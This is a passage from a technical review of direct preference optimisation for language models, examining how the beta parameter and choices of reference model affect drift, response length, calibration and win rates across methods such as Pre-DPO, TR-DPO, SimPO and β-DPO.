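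Better ranking did not lead to better responses. Both models ranked pairs best at a beta of 0.005, but at that value Mistral had its lowest score after DPO and Tülu 2 no longer produced usable text. A policy can rank two given responses correctly and still put most of its probability on poor responses outside the dataset.

### Extreme changes to a few tokens, and longer responses

Liu, Liu and Cohan compared a Mistral model's token probabilities before and after DPO to see what a smaller beta changes inside the model. They averaged the change in log-probability on the validation set for each token in the vocabulary. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, and a small group changed far more than the rest. More tokens had large changes at smaller betas.

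Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability. A model stops writing when it produces this token, so making it less likely leads to longer responses. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that outputs generally grew longer as beta fell. At beta 0.01, the best setting for Mistral, they were 75% longer on average than those of the SFT model. The win rates are corrected for length, so longer answers alone don't explain the higher scores.

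The KL divergence does little to prevent such extreme changes. Suppose the reference model gives the end-of-sequence token a 50% chance at some point in a response. If the policy lowers the token's log-probability by 10, the chance falls to about 0.002%, but this adds only 0.69 nats of divergence at that position. Removing the token entirely would add the same amount, because the divergence gives almost no weight to tokens the policy rarely generates. Even an explicit KL penalty would therefore be a weak safeguard against a model that almost never ends its responses.

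Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues sampled responses from each policy and measured how well response length alone predicted the log-ratio. Length explained more of the variation when the KL budget was small, and more for the 1B model than for the larger ones. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or little room to drift relies on the simplest features of the preference data, such as length.

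This is compatible with the finding that low betas make responses longer, because length's share of the policy's change can fall even as responses get longer. With a high beta, the policy may change only a little, with much of that change related to length. The policy changes in many ways when beta is low, so length can explain a smaller share of the total even if it increases more.

Length explains only part of over-optimisation. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length penalty to the training of the 2.8B model, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The penalty helped at some levels of KL divergence, but ordinary DPO did better at low levels.

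### Confident errors and calibration

Win rates are a poor measure of whether a model's confidence is justified. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models' confidence on 22,267 factual questions from the PopQA and TriviaQA benchmarks. They defined an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and a *confident error* as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

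Their beta sweep, published in September 2026, started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for a single pass:

| Beta | Confident errors | Share of all questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 1,615 | 7.25% | 47.8% | 0.3569 |
| 0.20 | 1,595 | 7.16% | 47.4% | 0.3699 |
| 0.10 | 1,630 | 7.32% | 47.2% | 0.3771 |
| 0.05 | 1,701 | 7.64% | 46.8% | 0.3889 |

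All three measures worsened slightly but steadily as beta fell from 0.20 to 0.05. The 106 additional confident errors amount to one for every 210 questions, an increase of 6.6%. Part of the increase reflects lower accuracy, since the policy at 0.05 gave about 130 more wrong answers in total. If the two policies had answered separate random sets of questions, a difference of 106 would be about two standard errors. They answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but there is only one result for each beta. Elsewhere in the paper, a repeat of the run at 0.10 gave 1,641 confident errors instead of 1,630.

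Beta did, however, make a considerable difference to how much harm this round of DPO did. DPO raised calibration error by 0.013 at beta 0.20 and by 0.032 at beta 0.05, about two and a half times as much. Total calibration error was large mainly because the starting model was already badly calibrated. In a separate comparison on the same questions, the original Mistral base model made 97 confident errors and its instruction-tuned version made 1,366. Changing beta in a later round of DPO could not make up for a difference that large.

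Other training choices had effects as large or larger. Replacing UltraFeedback with HH-RLHF at beta 0.10 added 88 confident errors, nearly as many as lowering beta from 0.20 to 0.05. Training on UltraFeedback for eight passes instead of one raised the count from 1,630 to 2,409, while accuracy fell by almost four points. (The calibration errors in that experiment are not comparable with those in the sweep: its one-pass row has the same 1,630 confident errors, but a calibration error of 0.282 instead of 0.377.)

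Huang and colleagues attribute the extra confident errors to DPO's continued pressure on margins. In support, they report results for a variant of the loss that stops pushing the margin Δ up once βΔ reaches a ceiling. This variant produced between 1,591 and 1,599 confident errors at each of the three betas, which fits their explanation. But because the ceiling applies to βΔ, it permits a margin four times as large at beta 0.05 as at 0.20. If the ceiling were what limited the margins, the results should still have varied with beta.

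### Beta, learning rate and training length

More training can also produce each of these effects of a lower beta. In the summarisation runs, the KL divergence rose when beta fell and when training continued. In the factual tests, confident errors increased with a lower beta and with additional passes. A sweep that keeps the learning rate fixed therefore finds the best beta for one amount of training, and the best beta may differ for another.

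Beta can seem to matter very little or a great deal, depending on how large the margins grow during training. In a comparison of betas 0.1 and 0.01 under Adam, beta has little direct effect on step size. If the learning rate is so low that margins reach only 5 nats, the final weight on a pair is 0.38 at beta 0.1 and 0.49 at beta 0.01, and the two policies will be similar. If margins reach 100 nats, the weight is still 0.27 at beta 0.01 but only 0.00005 at beta 0.1, where training on that pair has practically stopped. Under plain gradient descent, beta also multiplies every step, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

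The collapse of Tülu 2 at beta 0.005 is ambiguous for the same reason. The optimal policy for that beta may be bad, or the learning rate may have been too high for a loss whose gradient barely shrinks as margins grow. Retraining at 0.005 with a lower learning rate would help distinguish these explanations. Checkpoint selection may also have affected the comparison, since an earlier checkpoint might have improved scores more at some betas than at others. Liu, Liu and Cohan kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found to be a poor guide to quality.

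A more informative comparison would match policies by KL divergence. If policies trained at different betas are equally good after drifting equally far, then beta is just one way to control drift, and stopping early would work equally well. If one of them is better, beta has an effect beyond controlling drift. The closest evidence comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, who fitted curves relating win rate to KL divergence across runs with different betas. The curves fit well, which suggests that much of beta's influence on quality comes through drift. But policies with the same KL divergence can differ in other ways, such as how strongly they suppress the end-of-sequence token. Testing whether beta affects those differences would take a grid of betas and learning rates, with several seeds per combination and KL divergence measured throughout.

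## Controlled experiments that replace, update or remove the reference model

Beta only scales a comparison with the reference model, so changing that model can affect a run as much as changing beta. The reference is usually a copy of the policy's starting point, so every margin begins at zero. Ideally, the preference data also come from that model, as Song and colleagues assume in their guarantees. In practice they often don't. UltraFeedback's responses, for example, come from a mixture of other language models.

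A frozen reference model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. The policy takes roughly 112 GB when Adam updates all its parameters in the usual mixed precision, because it also needs gradients and optimizer state. Both responses in each pair must also pass through the reference model at every step. If the reference model's log-probability gap between the two responses is computed in advance, the model doesn't have to be loaded or run during training. This requires one stored number per pair, or 64,000 numbers for 64,000 pairs, and the numbers are valid only while the reference model stays fixed. With LoRA, switching off the added matrices recovers the starting model, so one copy can serve as both policy and reference.

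### A stronger model as the reference

When the reference isn't the model the policy started from, the policy's distance from the reference is no longer its distance from its starting point. A large beta then pulls the policy towards the reference and away from where it started.

Changing the reference model changes only the offset on each pair in the loss. Suppose the starting policy's log-probability for the preferred response is 5 nats lower than for the rejected one, while that of a stronger model used as the reference is 15 nats higher. The margin then starts at −20, and the pair's initial weight is almost 1 at beta 1 and 0.55 at beta 0.01, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a loss that averages the DPO loss over several reference models. For each pair, all the terms push the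 policy in the same direction, so the combination only averages the weights that the individual models would give that pair.

Liu, Liu and Cohan tested two stronger references in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, using the same Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B policies as in their beta sweep. One was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. The other was Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40%. The trained policies scored as follows:

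| Beta | Mistral 7B, Mistral v0.2 as reference | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 as reference | Tülu 2 7B, Mistral v0.2 as reference | Tülu 2 7B, Llama 3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.74% | 13.29% | 7.61% | 9.79% |
| 1 | **20.25%** | 9.59% | **7.85%** | **11.17%** |
| 0.1 | 19.58% | 10.99% | degenerate output | 10.31% |
| 0.01 | 17.18% | **15.37%** | degenerate output | 9.16% |
| 0.005 | 15.34% | 11.70% | degenerate output | 3.29% |

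With their own starting points as references, Mistral's best score was 16.25% and Tülu 2's was 10.46%. Mistral's gain from the related reference is the clearest result. It scored above 16.25% at every beta from 0.01 to 10, so the gain doesn't depend on a single setting. Tülu 2 improved by only 0.7 points with Llama 3 as its reference, which is within the noise of a benchmark with 804 prompts. With Mistral v0.2 as its reference, Tülu 2 scored below the 8.50% it had before DPO.

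Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the policy, for example by sharing a base model or pretraining data. Their results fit this explanation, since Tülu 2 comes from Llama 2, but two policies and two references are weak evidence for a general rule. Llama 3 70B also differs from Mistral 7B in both size and family. The policy and reference do not seem to need the same tokenizer. Llama 3 divides text into tokens differently from Tülu 2, but the runs still worked because DPO compares whole responses.

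The best beta was 1.0 when each policy used its more suitable reference, and 0.01 or 0.02 when it used its own starting point. This makes sense if the strong reference acts as a teacher, because a large beta then pushes the policy to match the teacher's relative probabilities for the two responses. Mistral scored 20.25%, almost level with its teacher's 20.55%. Part of the gain therefore comes from the data that trained the teacher, and we can't determine from this experiment how much restraint a policy needs.

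### A reference model trained on the same preferences

Liu, Liu and Cohan also used their own best DPO-trained Mistral as a stronger reference for a second run, which started again from the original model. The best beta was again 1.0, and the score rose from 16.24% to 16.75%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea into a method and tests it more widely. It first trains the policy with DPO or the reference-free SimPO and freezes the result. It then trains the original model with DPO on the same data, using the frozen model as the reference.

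In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of one half. In the second run of Pre-DPO, a pair starts with a weight of σ(βΔ₁), where Δ₁ is the margin that the frozen model from the first run reached on it. At beta 0.05, a pair with a first-run margin of 40 nats starts at 0.88, and one with a margin of −20 starts at 0.27. The reasoning is that this concentrates training on pairs that the first run learned and gives less weight to pairs that are mislabelled or conflict with the rest of the data.

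Pan and colleagues tuned beta and the learning rate separately for each method. These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates after correction for length. The last two columns give the best betas, with a DPO-trained reference in the case of Pre-DPO:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, DPO reference | Pre-DPO, SimPO reference | Best beta, DPO | Best beta, Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5% | 13.1% | 12.5% | 18.1% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
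| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 33.8% | 39.3% | 35.0% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 24.8% | 34.7% | 27.4% | 37.2% | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 51.7% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The two Base models went through SFT first. The second run improved on the first in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. Pre-DPO requires twice as much training, so Pan and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two passes over the data on the Llama models. It reached 11.0% and 35.2%, below Pre-DPO's 12.5% and 39.3%. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, although most of the individual differences are small and Pan and colleagues don't report repeated seeds.

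The evidence for the weighting explanation is less convincing. Pan and colleagues found higher average weights after Pre-DPO than after DPO, but a reference that already favours the preferred responses lowers the margins and so raises the weights almost automatically. A more direct test split the data in half. On the first half, a reference trained on that half gave 13.9%, one trained on the other half gave 12.9%, and ordinary DPO gave 11.6%. On the second half, all three results were between 13.8% and 14.1%.

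The larger beta in the second run is easy to misread as a closer tie to the original model. If both runs reached their ideal policies for the same reward, the two adjustments would add up:

$$\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta_1}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta_2}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(r\left(\frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}\right)\right)$$

For Qwen2.5 7B Base, Pre-DPO's betas of 0.005 and 0.2 combine to give the same ideal policy as a single DPO run at 0.0049, which is only slightly below the first beta. Anything else Pre-DPO adds must therefore come from how training reaches that policy.

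### Updating the reference during training

In 2024, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed moving the reference model while training continues. They called the method TR-DPO, for "trust region", a family of optimisation methods that limit each move to a neighbourhood of the current point. A *hard update* copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A *soft update* mixes their parameters after every step:

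$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

With α = 0 this is ordinary DPO. With α = 1 every margin is always zero, so every pair keeps a weight of one half, as in the unweighted version that Rafailov and colleagues found could degenerate. The recommended α of 0.6 is closer to α = 1 in effect than it looks, because if the parameters move steadily in one direction, the reference stays less than one step behind the policy and the margins remain tiny. Pan and colleagues also object that frequent updates make the weights more uniform. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that mixes the models only at intervals, which lets the margins grow between updates.

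Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to prevent DPO from making both the preferred and rejected responses less likely. They hypothesize that the loss surface flattens as margins grow, so a policy that has begun to lower both probabilities is hard to correct. Resetting the reference resets the margins, which restores the curvature. They tested their method, TR-DPO, on the small tree-shaped task where Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had seen probability move to unseen sequences. Averaged over 100 seeds, TR-DPO lowered the probability of those sequences and raised that of the preferred one. Resetting the reference also restores the gradient's size, so this result is better evidence that the method works than that the hypothesis is correct.

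On language models the results were positive but uneven. GPT-4 compared the outputs of Pythia models trained with TR-DPO and DPO at beta 0.05, on dialogue and summarisation. The models had 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Hard updates every 512 steps won more comparisons than they lost in five of the six combinations of model and task. Soft updates did so in three, and with the 6.9B model they lost more than they won on both tasks.

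The gains on Llama 3 8B look much larger. Starting from the base model after SFT, TR-DPO scored 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.2% for DPO. Starting from the Instruct model, it scored 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones, against 40.3% for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from the paper that introduced SimPO instead of retraining those models, so some of the difference may come from the set-up.

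They also compared policies that had drifted equally far, which most beta sweeps don't do. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF at several betas, with and without reference updates, and measured the KL divergence from the original SFT model. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. At low divergence, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. At higher divergence, DPO's scores fell, while TR-DPO's kept rising for longer and peaked higher. If this holds up, drift alone doesn't determine quality, and lowering beta is not equivalent to updating the reference. But the prompts were few and of one kind, and a language model did all the scoring.

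### Why drift accumulates at a constant beta

Each update discards the record of how far the policy has already moved. A pair whose weight had fallen almost to zero gets a weight of one half again, and training resumes pushing on it. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide* instead says that a growing KL penalty comes to dominate DPO's loss, which contains no such penalty.)

Suppose training reaches the ideal policy before each update and the reward stays the same. After k rounds at a constant beta, the exponents add up and the result is the ideal policy for a single run at β/k. The earlier example with three responses, whose rewards were 0, 1 and 2, shows how this looks from inside and outside the process at beta 1:

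| Rounds completed | Equivalent beta for a single run | KL divergence from the previous round (nats) | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.1 | below 0.001 | 1.61 |

A developer who measured drift only against the current reference would see the measured drift shrink towards zero while the policy's outputs lost nearly all their variety. Monitoring drift requires a copy of the original model, even if the loss no longer uses it.

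The same arithmetic applies to *iterative DPO*, in which each round's policy generates new responses, people or an automated judge evaluate them, and the updated policy becomes the reference for the next round. Sometimes the accumulated drift is intended. In *LLM-to-Flow Distillation*, De Santi, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) adapt generators of peptides and small molecules to goals stated in ordinary language, such as finding peptides with likely anticancer activity. The original generator may almost never produce a suitable design, so a single round of comparisons would have no good samples to prefer. A language model therefore sets an easier goal for each round and sorts the current samples into good and bad. DPO then updates the generator, using the previous round's generator as the reference. De Santi and colleagues report success on goals that neither the original generator nor methods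 based on reward models could meet. Their method changes the goals, the data and the reference together, so the results don't isolate the effect of updating the reference.

### When repeated updates settle, oscillate or collapse

Chen and colleagues analysed such loops mathematically in February 2026. Their main proofs concern IPO, and an appendix reaches the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. In each round the reference is a mixture of the current policy and a fixed original model:

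$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\,\alpha}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}$$

A second number, λ, is the share of the responses for comparison that comes from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. Written with beta as the KL weight, the process converges to a single policy from any starting point if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert A \rVert < 1$$

where A is the table of win probabilities minus one half, and ‖A‖ (its largest singular value) grows as preferences become more decisive. A larger beta, more outside data and a more firmly anchored reference all help stability.

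The condition is sufficient but not necessary, which a circular preference illustrates. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with a probability of 75%, and let all data come from the current policy. With a fixed reference that gives the three equal probabilities, the formula guarantees convergence above a beta of 0.217, and the policy oscillates below 0.144. With α = 0.5 these thresholds rise to 0.433 and 0.167. With α = 1, where each policy simply becomes the next reference, the policy oscillates at every beta. (These are betas for IPO, so the values don't carry over to DPO.)

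If preferences are consistent, the policy collapses when α = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that its entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, eventually falls in every round and tends to zero as the best response takes all the probability. With α below 1, the policy does not collapse completely, but the reference constrains it less than beta suggests. Setting the policy equal to its successor in their update rule shows that any policy the update leaves unchanged would also be left unchanged with a fixed reference and a beta of β(1 − α). Over many rounds, an α of 0.9 at beta 1 therefore behaves like a fixed reference at beta 0.1.

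They simulated 3,000 rounds on tables of preferences among four responses, built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. Oscillation grew with α and with λ/β in the 118 circular tables, and variety fell in the 4,924 consistent ones. The simulations used no language model, and each round reached its exact optimum. TR-DPO's short runs differ considerably from this setting, which may be why they show benefits and no collapse. But both of its update rules eventually remove the original model's influence, so a long enough run resembles α = 1.

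Researchers have not settled on one way to handle the reference model. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026), a DPO variant that also scores a response's reasoning, can use either a fixed reference or a slowly averaged one.

### What removing the reference amounts to

Deleting the reference model's log-probabilities from the DPO loss leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

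Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that this loss corresponds to maximising expected reward plus beta times the policy's entropy. If there are N possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of 1/N, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is log N minus the policy's entropy. Because log N is constant, penalising that divergence is the same as rewarding entropy, and the ideal policy is proportional to exp(r/β).

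The loss still has an implicit reference, but that reference gives random strings of characters the same probability as sensible answers. Raising beta therefore no longer moves the ideal policy back toward the SFT model. In the three-response example, the ideal policy at beta 10 has probabilities of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, whatever the starting model favoured. For a language model, raising beta in the same way moves the ideal policy toward random text. The starting model matters only because training begins there and stops before moving too far from it.

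The controlled comparison used Mistral 7B and gave each loss its own best beta. It included a third loss, whose reference is the SFT model's probability for the response without the prompt:

| Loss | Best beta | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Ranking accuracy, policy probability | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.57% | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84% | 69.7% | 745 |
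| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63% | 60.2% | 389 |

Removing the reference model lowered the score by 3.4 points and doubled the length of the answers, although the policy ranked held-out pairs better. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that the reference-free loss gave the end-of-sequence token more extreme probabilities than DPO did, but that those probabilities differed less between preferred and rejected responses.

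They say beta 100 worked best because of the entropy term, which would keep the policy from degenerating. Another explanation is that a high beta stops training on each pair early, which may keep the policy usable when there is no reference to hold it back. At beta 100, a pair stops contributing as soon as the policy favours the preferred response by a small fraction of a nat, whereas at 0.01 training would keep widening the gap for hundreds of nats.

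### SimPO, ORPO and a tuned DPO baseline

Successful methods without a reference model put something else in its place. In the form that Pan and colleagues give, SimPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. As in length-normalised DPO, beta is on a different scale: for two responses of 100 tokens, SimPO's typical beta of 2.5 multiplies the summed log-probabilities by only 0.025. The target γ adds pressure, because it asks for a gap beyond a correct ranking. With γ at 1.2, a pair's weight doesn't fall to 5% until the gap reaches about 1.7 nats per token. Nothing here ties the policy to its starting point, so the learning rate and the length of training have to do that. Pan and colleagues used a single pass over the data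 and note that SimPO carries a greater risk of the model forgetting earlier abilities.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred responses. This loss rises when those responses become less likely, which directly counters one of DPO's failures. It does not protect good responses that are missing from the data.

Claims that these methods beat DPO depend heavily on the beta used for DPO. ORPO scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2 in a set-up comparable to the Mistral runs. Zephyr, a DPO model trained at beta 0.1, scored 13.42%, but DPO at beta 0.01 scored 16.25%. Tuning beta was enough to reverse the order, though ORPO's score is less than two points from each DPO score.

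The evidence for SimPO is stronger. *ConfPO* (2025), whose method builds on SimPO, describes SimPO as clearly better than DPO on two benchmarks and finds no consistent advantage for many other variants, including ORPO. When Pan and colleagues tuned both methods, SimPO won by 2.6 and 9.9 points on the two Base models, but DPO won by 2.5 and 0.5 points on the two Instruct models. They suggest that the difference came from the data. The Instruct models trained on their own responses, in which the preferred and rejected answers differed less in length, so length normalisation had less to correct.

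Even this comparison leaves some doubt about the Base models. DPO's best beta there was 0.005, the lowest value searched, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) searched DPO betas down to 0.001 and SimPO betas from 0.05 to 5 or 10. Such different ranges are appropriate because the two betas multiply quantities on different scales.

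*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes HyPO, which is unrelated to the method of the same name by Song and colleagues. HyPO applies the ordinary DPO loss to pairs where the reference model already favours the preferred response, and behaves like a reference-free loss on the others. Suppose the reference model's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses is −20 nats and training has raised the policy's gap to −5. At beta 0.1, DPO computes a margin of 15 and gives the pair a weight of 0.18, although the policy still ranks it wrongly. Without the reference gap, the weight is 0.62. The drawback is that the policy moves furthest on the pairs where its ranking differs most from the reference model's, and if the label on such a pair is wrong, the reference no longer limits the error's effect.

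## Trials of methods that change beta during or after training

Ordinary DPO uses one beta for every pair throughout training. Some newer methods change beta as training proceeds, give each pair its own beta, or adjust beta's effect after training. The theory gives little reason to expect these changes to help, because a pair with a larger reward gap already has a larger ideal margin at any fixed beta.

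Giving each pair its own beta can make the pairs' targets incompatible. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. At beta 0.1 the ideal margins are 10, 10 and 20 nats, which are consistent because the first two add up to the third. If the last pair has a beta of 0.2, its ideal margin is 10, and no policy can meet all three targets. This conflict can't arise when each prompt has only one pair, because separate betas are then equivalent to a different KL weight for each prompt. The case for changing beta therefore depends on experiments.

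### How the best beta depends on the data

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared values of beta on three versions of the HH-RLHF dialogue data in *β-DPO*. The *low-gap* version kept the original pairs, whose responses tend to be similar in quality. For the *high-gap* version, they replaced each rejected response with one from a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B model. The third version mixed the two equally. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes for one pass over the data, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the preferred responses in the test data.

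Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33% on low-gap data, where the two responses in a pair are close in quality. A higher beta tended to improve the win rate on high-gap data, where one response is clearly better. Wu and colleagues conclude that low-gap pairs are informative and should get large updates, while a low beta overfits to high-gap pairs.

This is good evidence that the best beta depends on the data, but weaker evidence that the quality gap is the reason, because the replacement also changed the source of the rejected responses. A policy may learn to recognise the Pythia model's style and widen the margin on almost every pair, and a low beta lets those margins grow for longer. The rejected responses also resemble the policy's own outputs, so making them less likely changes those outputs more directly.

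### One beta per batch

β-DPO measures each pair by its scaled margin, M = β₀Δ, where β₀ is a baseline beta, usually 0.1. It then sets one beta for the whole batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]$$

Here M̄ is the batch's average scaled margin, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and α sets how much beta changes with the difference between them. With α at 0.6, a batch whose average is 0.5 above the running average gets a beta of 0.13, and one 0.5 below gets 0.07.

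The method also filters the data. It keeps 80% of each batch, choosing pairs at random with weights proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(M_i - M_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ is a running estimate of the spread of M. Pairs with unusually high or low margins are therefore the most likely to drop out. Wu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on HH-RLHF:

| Method | Win rate, 410M model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
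|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Changing beta only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

For the 1.4B model, β-DPO raised the win rate from 42.8% to 48.7%, but changing beta alone raised it only to 43.5%. Much of the gain for the two smaller models therefore depends on β-DPO's filter, which could also be used with a fixed beta.

Changing beta by batch is also a poor way to give different pairs different betas, because random batches are too alike. If 40% of the data are high-gap pairs, about two thirds of random batches of 64 contain between 22 and 29 of them, so the rule can't give high-gap pairs a very different beta from the rest. A higher beta can also strengthen the update on a batch of moderately easy pairs, although Wu and colleagues intend it to make the update more cautious. This is because raising beta steepens the loss on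 a pair whenever βΔ is below about 1.28.

Giving each pair its own beta by the same formula worked badly. With 40% high-gap data, the win rate was 29.2% for DPO, 34.9% for batch-level betas and 16.8% for pair-level betas. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers. Under the formula, outliers could cause it by making beta negative. At α = 0.6, this happens to any pair whose scaled margin is more than 1.67 below the running average, and training on that pair would teach the policy to prefer the rejected response unless the software sets a minimum beta.

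The pair-level version still did worse than a fixed beta when an external reward model measured the reward gap. In tests with SimPO and the reward model ArmoRM, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 53.7% with a fixed beta, 54.9% with batch-level betas and 49.1% with pair-level betas.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that pairs with small margins are especially informative. Discarding the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which have the smallest margins, improved the results. They suspect that many of these pairs are mislabelled, yet β-DPO lowers beta for batches with many small-margin pairs so that the policy can learn more from them.

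The main comparison ran DPO only at its default beta of 0.1, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A further test at betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 also favoured changing beta, but it included no values below 0.1, even though smaller betas had worked better on the low-gap data. The experiments compare win rates without matching the policies' KL divergence from the reference model, so they don't show that β-DPO produces better quality for the same drift.

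### A beta for each pair, chosen before training

SP²DPO takes the decision away from the policy's own margins. He and colleagues asked three language models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash) to judge each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs before training. Each judge rated the size of the difference, m, and its confidence that the label was right, c, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pair's beta is then

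$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27\, m_i c_i$$

In the full version, each of three judges answers three differently worded prompts. The method takes the median of m × c for each judge, converts it to a beta, and averages the three betas. The judges also name the main kind of difference, such as safety or style, but the formula doesn't use it.

Beta is 0.29 for a preference pair about whether a solution's acidity should rise or fall to bring its pH close to zero, where the rejected response gives the wrong answer. It is 0.06 for a pair in which the model explains in both responses that it can't display a picture of a dog and suggests searching for one.

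He and colleagues want clear errors to shape the policy more than debatable preferences do. If a clear error has a beta of 0.3 and a debatable preference has a beta of 0.03, the clear error has the larger gradient weight early in training, but the order reverses once both margins pass about 10 nats. At 20 nats, the debatable preference has 14 times the weight of the clear error. In a long training run, the debatable preferences could therefore end up with the larger margins.

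He and colleagues prove that fixed weights on the pairs' losses can't reproduce this behaviour, because the relative strength of the pairs' updates depends on the margin. SP²DPO still reweights pairs, since each beta affects an update only by scaling its pair's contribution, but the weights change during training.

They compared it with DPO at betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with a version that drew each pair's beta at random between 0.03 and 0.3. These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates after correction for length:

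| Starting model | No DPO | Random betas | DPO, best beta | SP²DPO, full version | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.0% | 39.4% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7% | – | 32.6% | – | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 32.0% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 34.2% |

SP²DPO did not reliably beat a tuned global beta. Its best version for each model scored 0.1 and 1.1 points higher than DPO on two models, and 0.6 and 1.3 points lower on the other two. This comparison favors SP²DPO, because He and colleagues used the test score to pick the best of 9 to 16 versions per model, against the best of three for DPO. The 16 Gemma versions average 41.1%, the same as the best DPO run. The SP²DPO runs on Gemma also used twice the batch size of the DPO runs, which could account for some of the difference.

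The DPO search included no beta below 0.1, even though SP²DPO could go as low as 0.03. All methods used the same learning-rate schedule, which may not suit them equally.

The best evidence that the judgments matter is the comparison with random betas, which the full version beat by 0.8 to 2.2 points on the three models tested. But each result comes from a single run, and the random betas may have had a different average from the judged ones. Shuffling the judged betas among the pairs would have kept the average the same. The full version also needs about 540,000 judgments, whereas DPO's sweep took three training runs per model. Developers can reuse the judgments for other models.

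### Changing the effect of beta after training

A developer can also approximate a different beta without training again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the ideal policy at beta, π\*. Dividing beta by a number λ gives a new ideal policy proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]^{\lambda}$$

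The closed form for π\* says that exp(r/β) equals Z(x) π\*/π_ref. Substituting this removes the reward, and Z(x) disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\; \pi^*(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

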